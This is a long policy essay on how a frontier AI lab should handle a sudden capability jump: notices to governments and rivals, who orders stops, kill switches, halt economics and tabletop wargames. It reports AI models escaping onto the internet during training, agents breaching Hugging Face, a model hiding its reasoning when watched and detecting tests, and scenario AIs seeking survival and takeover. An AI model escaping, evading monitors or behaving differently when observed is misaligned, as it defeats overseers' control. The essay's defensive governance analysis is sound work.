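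Officials don't need to know everything that would interest them. A testing institute can measure the prototype's abilities without learning how the lab trained it. If the institute later needs the training method to explain a fault, the lab can show it to one or two people on the lab's own machines.

#### Rivals

A developer should warn rivals about shared dangers quickly, even if it tells them nothing about the jump in its newest model's capabilities. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at a single testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first company to find such a fault can warn the others without revealing anything about its own model. It probably wouldn't need lawyers to send a warning about a broken sandbox, as it would to agree with rivals to stop training.

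If the prototype breaks into another organisation's systems, the developer should tell that organisation first. Lehane supports requiring prompt written notice whenever a model gets past someone's security without permission and reads, changes or destroys protected data. The victim can then fix the security flaw and work out what it lost.

#### Staff

The 1,940 employees who lost access will notice at once. If the lab doesn't explain why, they will guess, and some will guess correctly. The lab could tell them that it withdrew the model for safety tests and not as a punishment, what to say if anyone asks, and when they will hear more. It should share the test scores and the training method only with people who need them.

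Staff also have rights that the lab can't remove by contract. In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Reminding them of this on the first day is worthwhile, even if it seems risky, because someone who trusts the internal channel is less likely to go to a journalist.

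#### The public

The lab doesn't have to announce the prototype on the first day, and the earlier figures on rivals suggest that it shouldn't. But it does have to avoid lying. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except in good faith. If a reporter asks whether the lab has a dangerous new model, it is probably safe to decline to comment on unreleased work, but not to answer "no".

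Staying silent becomes harder to defend as the weeks pass. In September 2026 OpenAI published an incident disclosure framework that promised to lean towards transparency even when the company was unsure how significant an incident was. The hypothetical lab could set a date, for example six weeks after the discovery, to publish an account of the jump, the test results and the lab's halt, without the training method. Including this date in the first notice to the testing institute would make it harder for the lab to postpone publication quietly.

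### What governments should do with a notice

A notice helps little if the government has no plan for responding to it. Zhang and colleagues examine how China could prepare for catastrophic AI security incidents. Its national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Under Chinese law, authorities handle emergencies in a four-phase loop: they try to prevent and prepare for them, watch for early signs, respond and rescue people, and recover and rebuild. Chinese guidelines already apply this loop to AI services and define four levels of severity. But China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems that fall short of catastrophe.

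Zhang and colleagues focus on the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a set threshold. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI shows how this might look. It has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can trigger limits on further development or release.

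For the hypothetical lab, the loop could work like this. Before any jump, the government and the lab agree on a contact, a secure way to send messages, and which results would trigger a notice. The notice serves as the early warning. Government testers check the lab's results, and officials decide whether to alert the operators of critical systems. Response and rescue begin only if something goes wrong, such as an escape or a theft, and might include shutting down copies of the model and helping victims. In recovery, the government and the lab work out what happened and change the thresholds before training resumes.

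This plan's weakness is that surprises are hard to define in advance. A government can set thresholds for abilities it has thought of, but a capability jump may bring one that nobody listed. The EU code partly addresses this by calling for developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk level they have defined. A jump makes that estimate out of date, so requiring developers to correct it within a few days would reveal many surprises without anyone having to predict them.

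Fist and colleagues propose a response to AI that automates AI research. The government would first specify which research activities are dangerous and at what level. If a developer crossed that level, incentives would shift its computing power and staff from those activities to deploying existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. The developer could stay busy and profitable, which might make it more willing to report. They also want the White House to decide which agency does what, because notifying five agencies would take a lab longer and make a leak more likely.

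They would judge every such policy partly by whether it puts more cautious companies at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for early notice, because if the government restricts only the lab that reported a jump, the next lab to find one will keep quiet. Officials who receive a notice should therefore also check the lab's closest competitors, and apply any temporary limits to every company with a similar model.

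## Who decides and in what order

Each of the five steps needs someone with the authority to order it, including at night, when a worrying result may arrive. In September 2026 OpenAI learned how much time a lab can lose when its staff aren't sure whether to stop. During training, one of its research models got onto the internet without permission. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

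NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed the run had permission to continue because it was still going. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI's existing rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt should have ended the run about two hours earlier.

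Besides a written rule, staff need to know which of them gives the order, and to have practised giving it. In Help Net Security's *A CISO walks through executive incident response hour by hour* (2026), Mario DiNatale, head of information security at Odyssey Group, goes through a simulated cyberattack in which the company appoints a crisis manager, sets out who can approve what, and moves its conversations to a channel outside its normal network. DiNatale wants executives to make seven decisions, write them down and rehearse them before any real attack.

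The separate channel may matter even more to the hypothetical lab, because some of its 300 automated jobs could be reading internal messages, including the plans to restrict the prototype. In DiNatale's simulation, the company also starts limiting suppliers' access days before the attack, when tension between two countries rises. A lab could similarly start limiting access whenever a large training run nears its end.

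Settling authority early also helps because people judge a halt differently once they know what it will delay. A chief executive may easily agree in January that the head of safety can stop a training run, but has reasons to reopen the question in June, when stopping would delay a particular model by six weeks.

### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research job that gets output from a model. Each job registers and receives an identification number. When the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. A stop order removes the permission, so the job gets no more output even if its own shutdown function has failed. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions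 instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, model output stops too. This is the safer way for it to fail, although a fault in this one system could interrupt research across the company.

The difference in speed is large. If 200 copies of the hypothetical lab's prototype kept working, they would do 500 hours of work in two and a half hours, but less than two hours of work in 35 seconds.

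But the 35 seconds start only when a researcher or the monitoring system gives the order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Control Room would have solved the mechanical problem in September, but staff would still have had to decide whether to use it. The rest of a stopped job may also keep running without the model, so responders have to check for programs the model started earlier. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms, so it's hard to tell how readily staff give the order.

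Decision-makers may have more time than they think. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The test somewhat favors the newer monitoring, which OpenAI improved with that incident in mind, but 30 hours would still be plenty of time to reach a senior manager.

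### Who can order each step

On-call staff at OpenAI can stop a single job, but the company's leadership makes larger decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders who review test findings, advises the leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. That power is of little use for a prototype that the company doesn't plan to release.

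OpenAI wrote that the conclusions of its new reviews between stages of development "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so consulting the group seems to be optional.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, decided whether to release models that needed stronger safeguards. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these roles may have changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named an AGI Safety Council and two other internal committees that could review the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold.

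| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one running job | A researcher, the monitoring system or on-call teams | Little is public | Little is public |
| Order deeper tests | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Little is public |
| Restrict further development | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, after an internal council reviews the plan |
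| Approve or delay a release | Leadership; the board committee can delay it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | AGI Safety Council |

Security staff are usually responsible for protecting the weights. OpenAI already requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, so its security team could tighten that rule in an emergency. OpenAI also has a response plan for safety incidents, but at all three companies the chief executive would presumably be responsible for telling a government about a jump in capability when nothing has gone wrong.

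A board is too slow to make decisions in the first hour. It can do more good beforehand by deciding who may act without its approval and how long a restriction lasts before directors have to review it.

### When the same person bears the cost

According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), in March 2025 Sam Altman made Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, responsible for advancing "capability and safety" and for turning research into products faster. Intelligibberish, a minor website, relays a report by The Information in *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* that in 2026 Altman also handed direct oversight of the safety team to Chen and of security to the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI may have reorganised since. If the report is right, Chen hears the safety team's case for a halt and is also responsible for the models that a halt would delay.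 Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for both the company's revenue and its safety decisions.

An executive responsible for both development and safety can move engineers and chips to safety work the same day, while a separate head of safety may control very few chips. But a halt is certain to disrupt the executive's own plans, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. This gives executives at any lab an incentive to keep going. In a lawsuit reported by ITPro, California accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", though no court has yet ruled on that claim.

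Conflicts of interest also arise in lower-level decisions. When a monitor pauses one of OpenAI's long-running sessions, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The user probably understands the task best but also wants it finished. It is fine for the user to decide about a harmless file error, but if the model may have crossed a security boundary, somebody who isn't waiting for the result should decide.

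The company also judges when a halt can end. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it writes the standard it must meet before restarting. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary.

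### Acting on a doubtful alarm

Most alarms will be false, and stopping for every one of them is expensive. Suppose an alarm suggests that the prototype is preparing to copy itself out of the lab. Staff think there is a 2% chance that this is real, and a hold on all work with the model would cost $50 million. Both figures are invented. If *H* is the harm that the hold would avert when the alarm is real, the hold pays when:

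0.02 × *H* > $50 million, which means *H* > $2.5 billion

The $2.5 billion threshold applies to the harm the hold would avert, which may be less than the total. If the hold would prevent only half of the damage, the total damage would have to exceed $5 billion to justify it. Adding up the cost of false alarms gives the same $2.5 billion threshold. If 2% of alarms are real, the lab would hold its work 50 times for each real danger and spend $2.5 billion doing so. By then, many of its staff would have stopped taking alarms seriously.

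The possible size of the disaster matters more than the exact probability. Amodei forecast hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from hijacked computers. If a hold would avert $200 billion of harm, it is worth its cost even if the alarm has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being real. A tired responder can usually tell whether an alarm concerns a broken test or a possible escape, even though they can't tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance.

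An executive who thinks mainly about the company will be too reluctant to order the hold. Suppose only a tenth of the harm would reach the lab, through lawsuits and lost customers. An executive who counted only that tenth would order the hold only if it averted more than $25 billion in total harm. The lab should therefore agree beforehand to count harm to outsiders in full.

Smaller, reversible steps need much less evidence. If stopping one run for an hour costs $100,000, the stop pays at the same 2% when it averts more than $5 million of harm. It also gives staff time to investigate. Suppose that in an hour they can rule out nine in ten false alarms and never wrongly dismiss a real one. If the alarm still stands after that hour, the chance that it is real has risen to

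0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

and the $50 million hold now pays if it averts about $300 million of harm.

The lab needs more evidence before taking a lasting step because it can't undo the step if it later learns it was wrong. It can restart a job in an afternoon, but it can't take back an announcement or recover weights after deleting the only copy. A halt is only partly reversible because training can resume, but the lab doesn't regain the lead it lost. Waiting can also have lasting effects, since someone could steal the weights in the meantime. The lab should therefore take a reversible step immediately rather than wait until it is sure.

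### Where the steps conflict

Evaluators want to bring out the prototype's hidden abilities by giving it tools, removing its refusals and training it further. Security staff want fewer people with access to the weights and no network connection. OpenAI faced this conflict in August, when its security rules delayed some tests of Astra. The hypothetical lab could have the 5 people who handle the weights do any extra training for the evaluators. The 25 evaluators would then have to wait for those 5 people, so the lab should decide each morning which tests matter most.

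An emergency stop can also destroy evidence. If an engineer switches off the machines immediately, records in their memory may be lost, and it may be impossible to reconstruct what the prototype did. It is better to cut off the model's output first, then disconnect the machines from the network, save the records and shut down.

Any notice to a government can leak and makes the weights a more attractive target, so the lab should tighten access to them before sending one. This takes about a day, so it doesn't justify delaying the notice until a full set of test results is ready.

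A halt may alert rivals, and the lab can't expect them to slow down in return. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic was now in a strong enough position to hold back its most powerful models until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in early November. The hypothetical lab can begin its halt quietly by not starting the successor's training run, but the engineers who were going to run it will soon find out.

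### The first thirty days

In the hypothetical lab's timetable, the number of people who have to agree grows as the decisions become harder to reverse:

| Time | Who decides | Decision | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The on-call safety lead, alone | Stop the 300 automated jobs and all use of tools; cap outgoing data; save the logs | The previous model scores just as high in the same setup, so there was no jump |
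| Day 1 | Chief executive and head of safety | Cut access to 60 people, 5 of whom can reach the weights; halt RL and the successor; begin tests without tools | The logs suggest that someone has copied the weights, so the lab calls security agencies that night |
| Day 3 | Heads of safety and security | Begin agent tests on isolated machines | The prototype finds a serious hole in the sandbox's code, so engineers fix it first |
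| Day 14 | Chief executive, head of safety and one outside director | Renew access for those who still need it; allow short RL runs to correct faults | Deception gets worse in the first short run, so RL stops again |
| Day 30 | The board, after hearing from outside evaluators | Resume larger RL runs on the prototype; keep the successor on hold until at least week six | The prototype escapes in a test, or the evaluators can't confirm the repairs, so all large runs stay on hold |

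The on-call lead acts alone in the first hour because a mistaken stop does little harm and finding the chief executive could take all night. The chief executive and head of safety then have to confirm or lift the lead's order within 24 hours. If one of them doesn't answer within an hour, a named deputy takes over. If nobody decides in time, the restrictions stay, because otherwise an executive could end them by not responding.

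The lab makes its first irreversible decision on the evening of day 2, when it sends its notice to CAISI. The chief executive signs the notice after the head of security confirms that the weights are under tighter control. If the first day's scores turn out to be a testing error, the lab doesn't send it.

On day 14 the lab also checks whether it is using the halt well. If it planned to finish 8 of 20 repairs to its isolation and monitoring by then but has finished only 2, the crisis manager has to find out why. More engineers may help, but if the repairs depend on equipment that won't arrive for months, the lab needs a different plan.

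By day 30 the lab has used up about a quarter of its lead over its nearest US rival. The chief executive will probably want to restart everything, which is one reason to give the decision to the board. Few directors can judge a test of a sandbox, so they should hear directly from the people who ran the tests, with the chief executive out of the room for part of the meeting.

These dates are deadlines, and a bad result can bring a decision forward. If the prototype tries to escape on day 9, the on-call lead stops everything again and the timetable starts over.

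### When a few people command the prototype

This timetable leaves a small group in charge of a very powerful system. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could build up power in secret, and one person within the company could do the same. If the chief executive chooses the 60 users, gives orders to the 5 people with access to the weights and controls what the board hears, almost nobody can object. The chief executive could then ask the prototype how to outmanoeuvre a regulator, or which employees are likely to talk to journalists, and describe this as a security review.

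A sensible rule is to let any one of the 60 people stop the prototype but require two people from different departments to restart it, widen access or approve a new use. If each person wrongly stops a run once a year, the lab will have slightly more than one false stop a week, costing $6 million a year at $100,000 each. The second signature may add a few hours to each restart. An outside director should also sign decisions that the lab can't reverse. If there are six of these in the first month and each takes a day, the lab loses up to six days, or about 5% of its four-month lead.

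Logs are useful only if the people in charge can't edit them. The lab could send a copy of every request to a store that only the outside director and an independent evaluator control. This hardly slows the users, but somebody has to read the requests. If 60 people each make 20 requests a day and a reader needs a minute for each, that is 20 hours of reading a day, enough work for about three people. The readers could instead check a random tenth, which takes two hours, as long as nobody in the group knows which requests will be checked.

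Outside observers can compare the logs with what executives tell the board. Under the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, Apollo Research will see selected unreleased models, behaviour that the monitors flagged and records of how staff intervened, so it could check whether anyone acted on the alarms. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Both agreements provide for assessment and reporting, but ITPro doesn't mention any power to stop a run.

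Observers who already work inside the lab slow it down very little. Giving them a veto would slow it down more, because they would have to understand every decision well enough to take responsibility for it, and they might block something urgent by mistake. As a compromise, the lab could give observers the right to reach the outside director the same day without going through the chief executive.

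Staff who object need protection as well. Objections from inside can change a decision, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Anonymity won't protect someone in a small group. If only 5 people can access the weights and one reports a secret copy, the chief executive can guess who it was. The lab should promise in writing that nobody will lose their job, pay or shares for objecting in good faith, and have the outside director enforce this.

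An objection to a lasting decision could delay it for up to 24 hours while somebody outside the chain of command answers in writing, but it should never delay an emergency stop. Some objections will be wrong, and a few people may use the rule to stall. If ten separate objections each delay the lab by a day in the first month, it loses about 8% of its lead, and the chief executive will want to suspend the rule. Suspending it should require the outside director's signature as well as the chief executive's, and the lab should tell all 60 people the same day.

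## Which of the steps change the outcome

By day 30 of its timetable, the hypothetical lab has taken all five steps. It may still not have changed the outcome, because a lab can carry out a step perfectly without preventing the disaster.

A step changes the outcome only if three conditions hold. The harm was likely without the step, the step would prevent it, and the harm does not then come from another developer. Each of these is a matter of degree, so they fit into a simple product:

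risk removed = *p* × *e* × (1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the chance of the harm if the lab does nothing, *e* is the share of that chance the step removes, and *s* is the chance that another developer causes the same harm anyway. Say the prototype has a 10% chance of doing catastrophic damage, and a step would remove 60% of that. If a rival's model has a 50% chance of doing the same damage soon afterwards, the step lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points instead of 6. The lab can raise *e* by working harder, but has much less influence over *s*.

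### The test applied to each step

Restricting internal use works best against harms that only this lab's model could cause. If the prototype plants a flaw in the lab's own code, *s* is close to zero, because no competitor would have done that otherwise. For a global botnet *s* is higher, because a rival's agents could build one a few months later. Restriction also works only while it lasts, so if the lab restores all 2,000 accounts on day 60 without having learned anything, it has only delayed the harm by two months.

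Emergency evaluations prevent harm only when a result changes a decision, as one did when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes a case where the results didn't stop a release. Testers found that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The hypothetical lab can guard against this by writing down, for each test, which result would make it act differently. If no result would, the evaluators should run a different test.

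A halt to further training most often fails the second condition, because its protection ends when training resumes. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If that is roughly right, the delay from this kind of halt has almost no effect, and the halt's value depends on what the lab repairs in the meantime.

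Protecting the weights does well on the third condition, because theft is one way someone else could cause every harm the lab had just prevented. The second condition is again doubtful, since new defences may barely hinder a top-priority state operation. Protection also loses value with time. If the lab has estimated its lead correctly, the best Chinese developer will have built something equally good in about nine months, and would then gain little from stealing the prototype.

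Notifying governments can get the lab some help with security, but it matters mainly because officials might restrain other developers, which the lab can't do itself. It is very uncertain whether they would. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". By November, Amodei could point to White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline doesn't limit anyone, but officials who received the lab's notice could use it to raise the matter with Beijing.

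### Two forecasts for a careful company

In 2022 two forecasters extended Karnofsky's scenario and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. One estimated 25% and the other 56%. Both kept Karnofsky's assumptions about Magma's caution and its lead.

The more pessimistic forecaster was over 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values good enough for people to trust it with the whole future. The 25% came from listing the most promising ways to get such an AI and giving each a rough probability, such as 10% for unforeseen theoretical insights.

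The more optimistic forecaster assumed that an AI that does what its developers intend would be enough. This forecaster put the chance of getting such an AI by default, without months of extra work, at 10% to 60%. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants to help it. With them, Magma would avoid catastrophe 50% to 90% of the time, and without them only 10% of the time. The middle of each range gives:

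0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61

The forecaster's own calculation used the full ranges and gave 56%. Much of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from different assumptions about how good Magma's AI has to be.

The two forecasters also gave ranges, 10% to 50% and 42% to 78%, for where they thought the estimate might end up after a few months of full-time work on the question. The ranges are wide and barely overlap.

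The forecasters then made a rough estimate of how much doubling the effort on AI risk would help. They asked what would happen if half the people working on it, weighted by talent, disappeared, because they found this easier to imagine than a doubling. The pessimist expected the loss to remove 3% of Magma's chance of success, with a range of 0.5% to 10%, which would lower the 25% chance by about three quarters of a percentage point. The optimist expected it to remove 0.4%, with a range of 0.1% to 2%, which would lower the 56% chance by about a fifth of a point.

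The pessimist reasoned that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. The optimist thought it fairly unlikely that anyone could fix the problem.

These figures are a poor guide to the effect of the five steps. The forecasters called them rough, and their estimates of the value of effort differ by a factor of seven. The figures also cover everyone working on AI risk, while the lab's steps fall in a few critical weeks, when the pessimist thought extra alignment work could be especially important. Both forecasters assumed that Magma is already careful, so the figures don't show what would happen if it left its weights unprotected.

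The same forecasters also argued for evaluations because even a careful lab can be unlucky, and testing may show that its AI is probably worse aligned than a rival's. In their toy model, a lab that puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival would still prefer the rival's AI in about 30% of cases after testing its own. Testing helps in these cases only if the lab can then stand aside, for example under an agreement to deploy the best-aligned AI, whoever built it.

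### One or two extra years

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful about extra time. He argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people much. He compares studying those models to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

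This partly answers the forecasters' pessimism, because they were writing before such models existed. But Amodei doesn't say how much the risk would fall, and a year or two is much longer than the hypothetical lab can gain alone. Suppose 18 extra months would halve the risk, with each week removing the same fraction of the remaining risk. Six extra weeks would then lower it by only about 5%.

Lifland, who made the more pessimistic of the two forecasts, thinks a year or two is too little and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and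 countries.

If Amodei is right, the United States may be able to gain enough time without giving up its lead. If Lifland is right, the lab can't gain enough time through its own steps, which are mainly useful for preventing an early disaster and making an agreement more likely.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes how superhuman AI might arrive. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the race and has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, its most capable model, which may be misaligned. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company finds that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and humanity survives.

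Shutting down Agent-4 meets all three conditions of the test. The model is dangerous, the company can still stop it, and no US rival is close enough to take its place. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the last condition by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only one month behind. If a company in that position lost six weeks by shutting down its best model, both competitors could overtake it. The hypothetical lab has a four-month lead, so it could make the same decision with less risk of being overtaken.

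A teaching guide, also titled *AI 2027*, explains that the scenario drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and that its creators recommend neither ending. A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The forecast dates have also moved. In February 2026 the creators judged that progress was at about two thirds of the pace they had expected, and they moved the likely arrival of general AI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that they shortened their forecast again after METR's study of Anthropic that autumn. A lab should not base the length of a halt on forecasts that change so much within a year.

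### What players do in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the labs, the governments and sometimes the AI itself. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, usually with 8 to 12 players in all. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between projects, including safety, and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be public or secret. A facilitator decides the results of these choices. At the end, every team that has built the most advanced kind of AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

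Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Companies told governments how important safety was but often neglected it in their own research until the last moment, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some teams signed agreements to slow down and secretly broke them. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader. Good endings almost always required competitors to coordinate, preferably through strictly verified agreements.

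The AI Futures Project runs a different game, where one player plays the AI. Adler describes a session with about a dozen people in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, and the resulting AI put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

In another session, the US government led an international pause and the humans won easily. When China was cautious and the United States was not, the AIs won. The US labs in that game missed the AI's desire for power because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would not have engaged in anyway.

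RAND has run games about how governments might respond. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises one in which players advised the US president after China built an AI that closed security holes in Chinese networks at unprecedented speed. Many wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access to those networks before they lost it, and some suggested trying to acquire the model. The players lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a separate series of 26 two-hour games on economic disruption, in which players found no easy answer to whether the United States should slow down or keep pace with China.

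Early notice from the hypothetical lab would give officials some of the information those players lacked. But if a rival government learned of the prototype, it might consider the same kinds of attack.

All of this is weak evidence about the real world. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* also ran the games and wrote the paper, and they filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. The designers also built the game so that companies outpace governments unless governments act early, so the finding that governments are slow comes partly from the rules.

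The rules also favour coordination, because a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Suppose three teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system. The chance that all three succeed is 51%. It rises to 61% if one team raises its own chance to 95%, and to 86% if all three do. Coordination may be just as valuable in reality, but a game with this rule can't prove it. The games are more useful for showing what people might try than for predicting who would win.

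### An example with four risks

Invented figures can at least show what the value of each step depends on. Suppose the hypothetical lab faces four separate risks of catastrophe over the next year:

| Source of the risk | Chance | What the lab does | Effect | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model | 4% | Restricts use, evaluates and halts | Halves the risk | 2 |
| Theft | 3% | Protects the weights | Cuts the risk by a third | 1 |
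| A rival's model | 8% | Notifies the government | 20% chance of common limits that halve the risk | 0.8 |
| Misuse by those who hold the prototype | 2% | Requires second signatures and outside checks of the logs | Halves the risk | 1 |

A rival's model is the largest danger, but on these figures the lab reduces the risk most by dealing with its own model, because it has more control over that one. The notice reduces the risk least. If the notice had a 50% chance of producing common limits, it would reduce the risk by 2 points, as much as halving the risk from the lab's own model.

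The order of the steps also depends on other assumptions. If the prototype posed a risk of only 1%, halving it would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, less than the notice would even at 20%. If the lab's defences worked well enough against states to cut the risk of theft by two thirds, they would reduce the total risk by 2 points instead of 1.

The table also leaves out what the steps cost. Suppose losing the whole lead would raise the risk from a rival by 4 points, from 8% to 12%, and losing part of it would raise the risk in proportion. The net benefit of the three steps that halve the lab's own risk then depends on how much of its lead a six-week halt uses up:

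| Lead | Share used up | Added risk from a rival | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 100% | 4 points | −2 points |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 2 points | 0 |
| 17.3 weeks (over the nearest US rival) | 35% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 39 weeks (over the best Chinese developer, if all US labs halt) | 15% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

With a lead of less than 12 weeks, the halt does more harm than all three steps prevent. Even with a longer lead, the lab should compare that harm with what the halt adds to the other two steps. If restricting use and running evaluations would prevent 1.2 points of harm on their own, the halt prevents only another 0.8, less than the 1.4 it causes at the lab's actual lead. The halt would be worthwhile if the other US labs halted too, because the harm it causes would fall to 0.6 points.

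The notice adds much less risk. In the earlier example, the added chance of a leak shortened the lead by about two days on average, which adds less than 0.1 points of risk here. The notice would therefore be worth sending even if it had only a 2% chance of producing common limits. This estimate leaves out the danger that a government seizes the prototype or speeds up the race, which could outweigh the benefit.

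Adding up the points slightly overstates the reduction in risk. If the four risks are independent, the total is 16%, not 17%, because more than one could occur in the same year. Halving the risk from the lab's own model lowers the total to 14.3%, a reduction of about 1.7 points instead of 2. If the risk from a rival were 50%, the same improvement would lower the total by just under 1 point, because half the time the rival would cause a catastrophe anyway.

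### What one lab can achieve

Amodei comes closest to arguing that careful practice by one lab is enough, though he also wants laws. In his November essay, he writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

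Alberto notes that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for Amodei's view. But thezvi objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the evidence would be stronger if a rival voluntarily made a bigger one that Anthropic had made first, such as the 14-day wait.

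Others think only joint limits can make much difference. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. So nobody wants to slow down first, even if everyone agrees that a slowdown would make AI safer. According to thezvi, alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

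OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and was still releasing leading models in November, which counts slightly against Rodriguez's argument. But the pauses were short. The case for joint limits would be stronger if a lab halted for three months, lost its lead and its best researchers, and then saw a rival repeat the mistake it had stopped to fix.

Joint limits may be unlikely now, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will for them might grow dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Frontier AI also depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which would help governments enforce limits.

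A third group worries that holding back would give the lead to worse actors. This is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. ChinaTalk replies that a US slowdown would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. Each step up in capability also takes several times more computing power than the one before. If it took ten times more, a lab that gave up half its chips would fall back only about a third of a step.

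This worry would be justified if Chinese labs kept improving at their old pace after US labs had slowed down and held back new models for six months. If Chinese labs slowed too, ChinaTalk would be right that the US may not need an agreement with China to regulate. Outside evaluators could also run the same tests on both developers' models to check whether the new leader was less careful.

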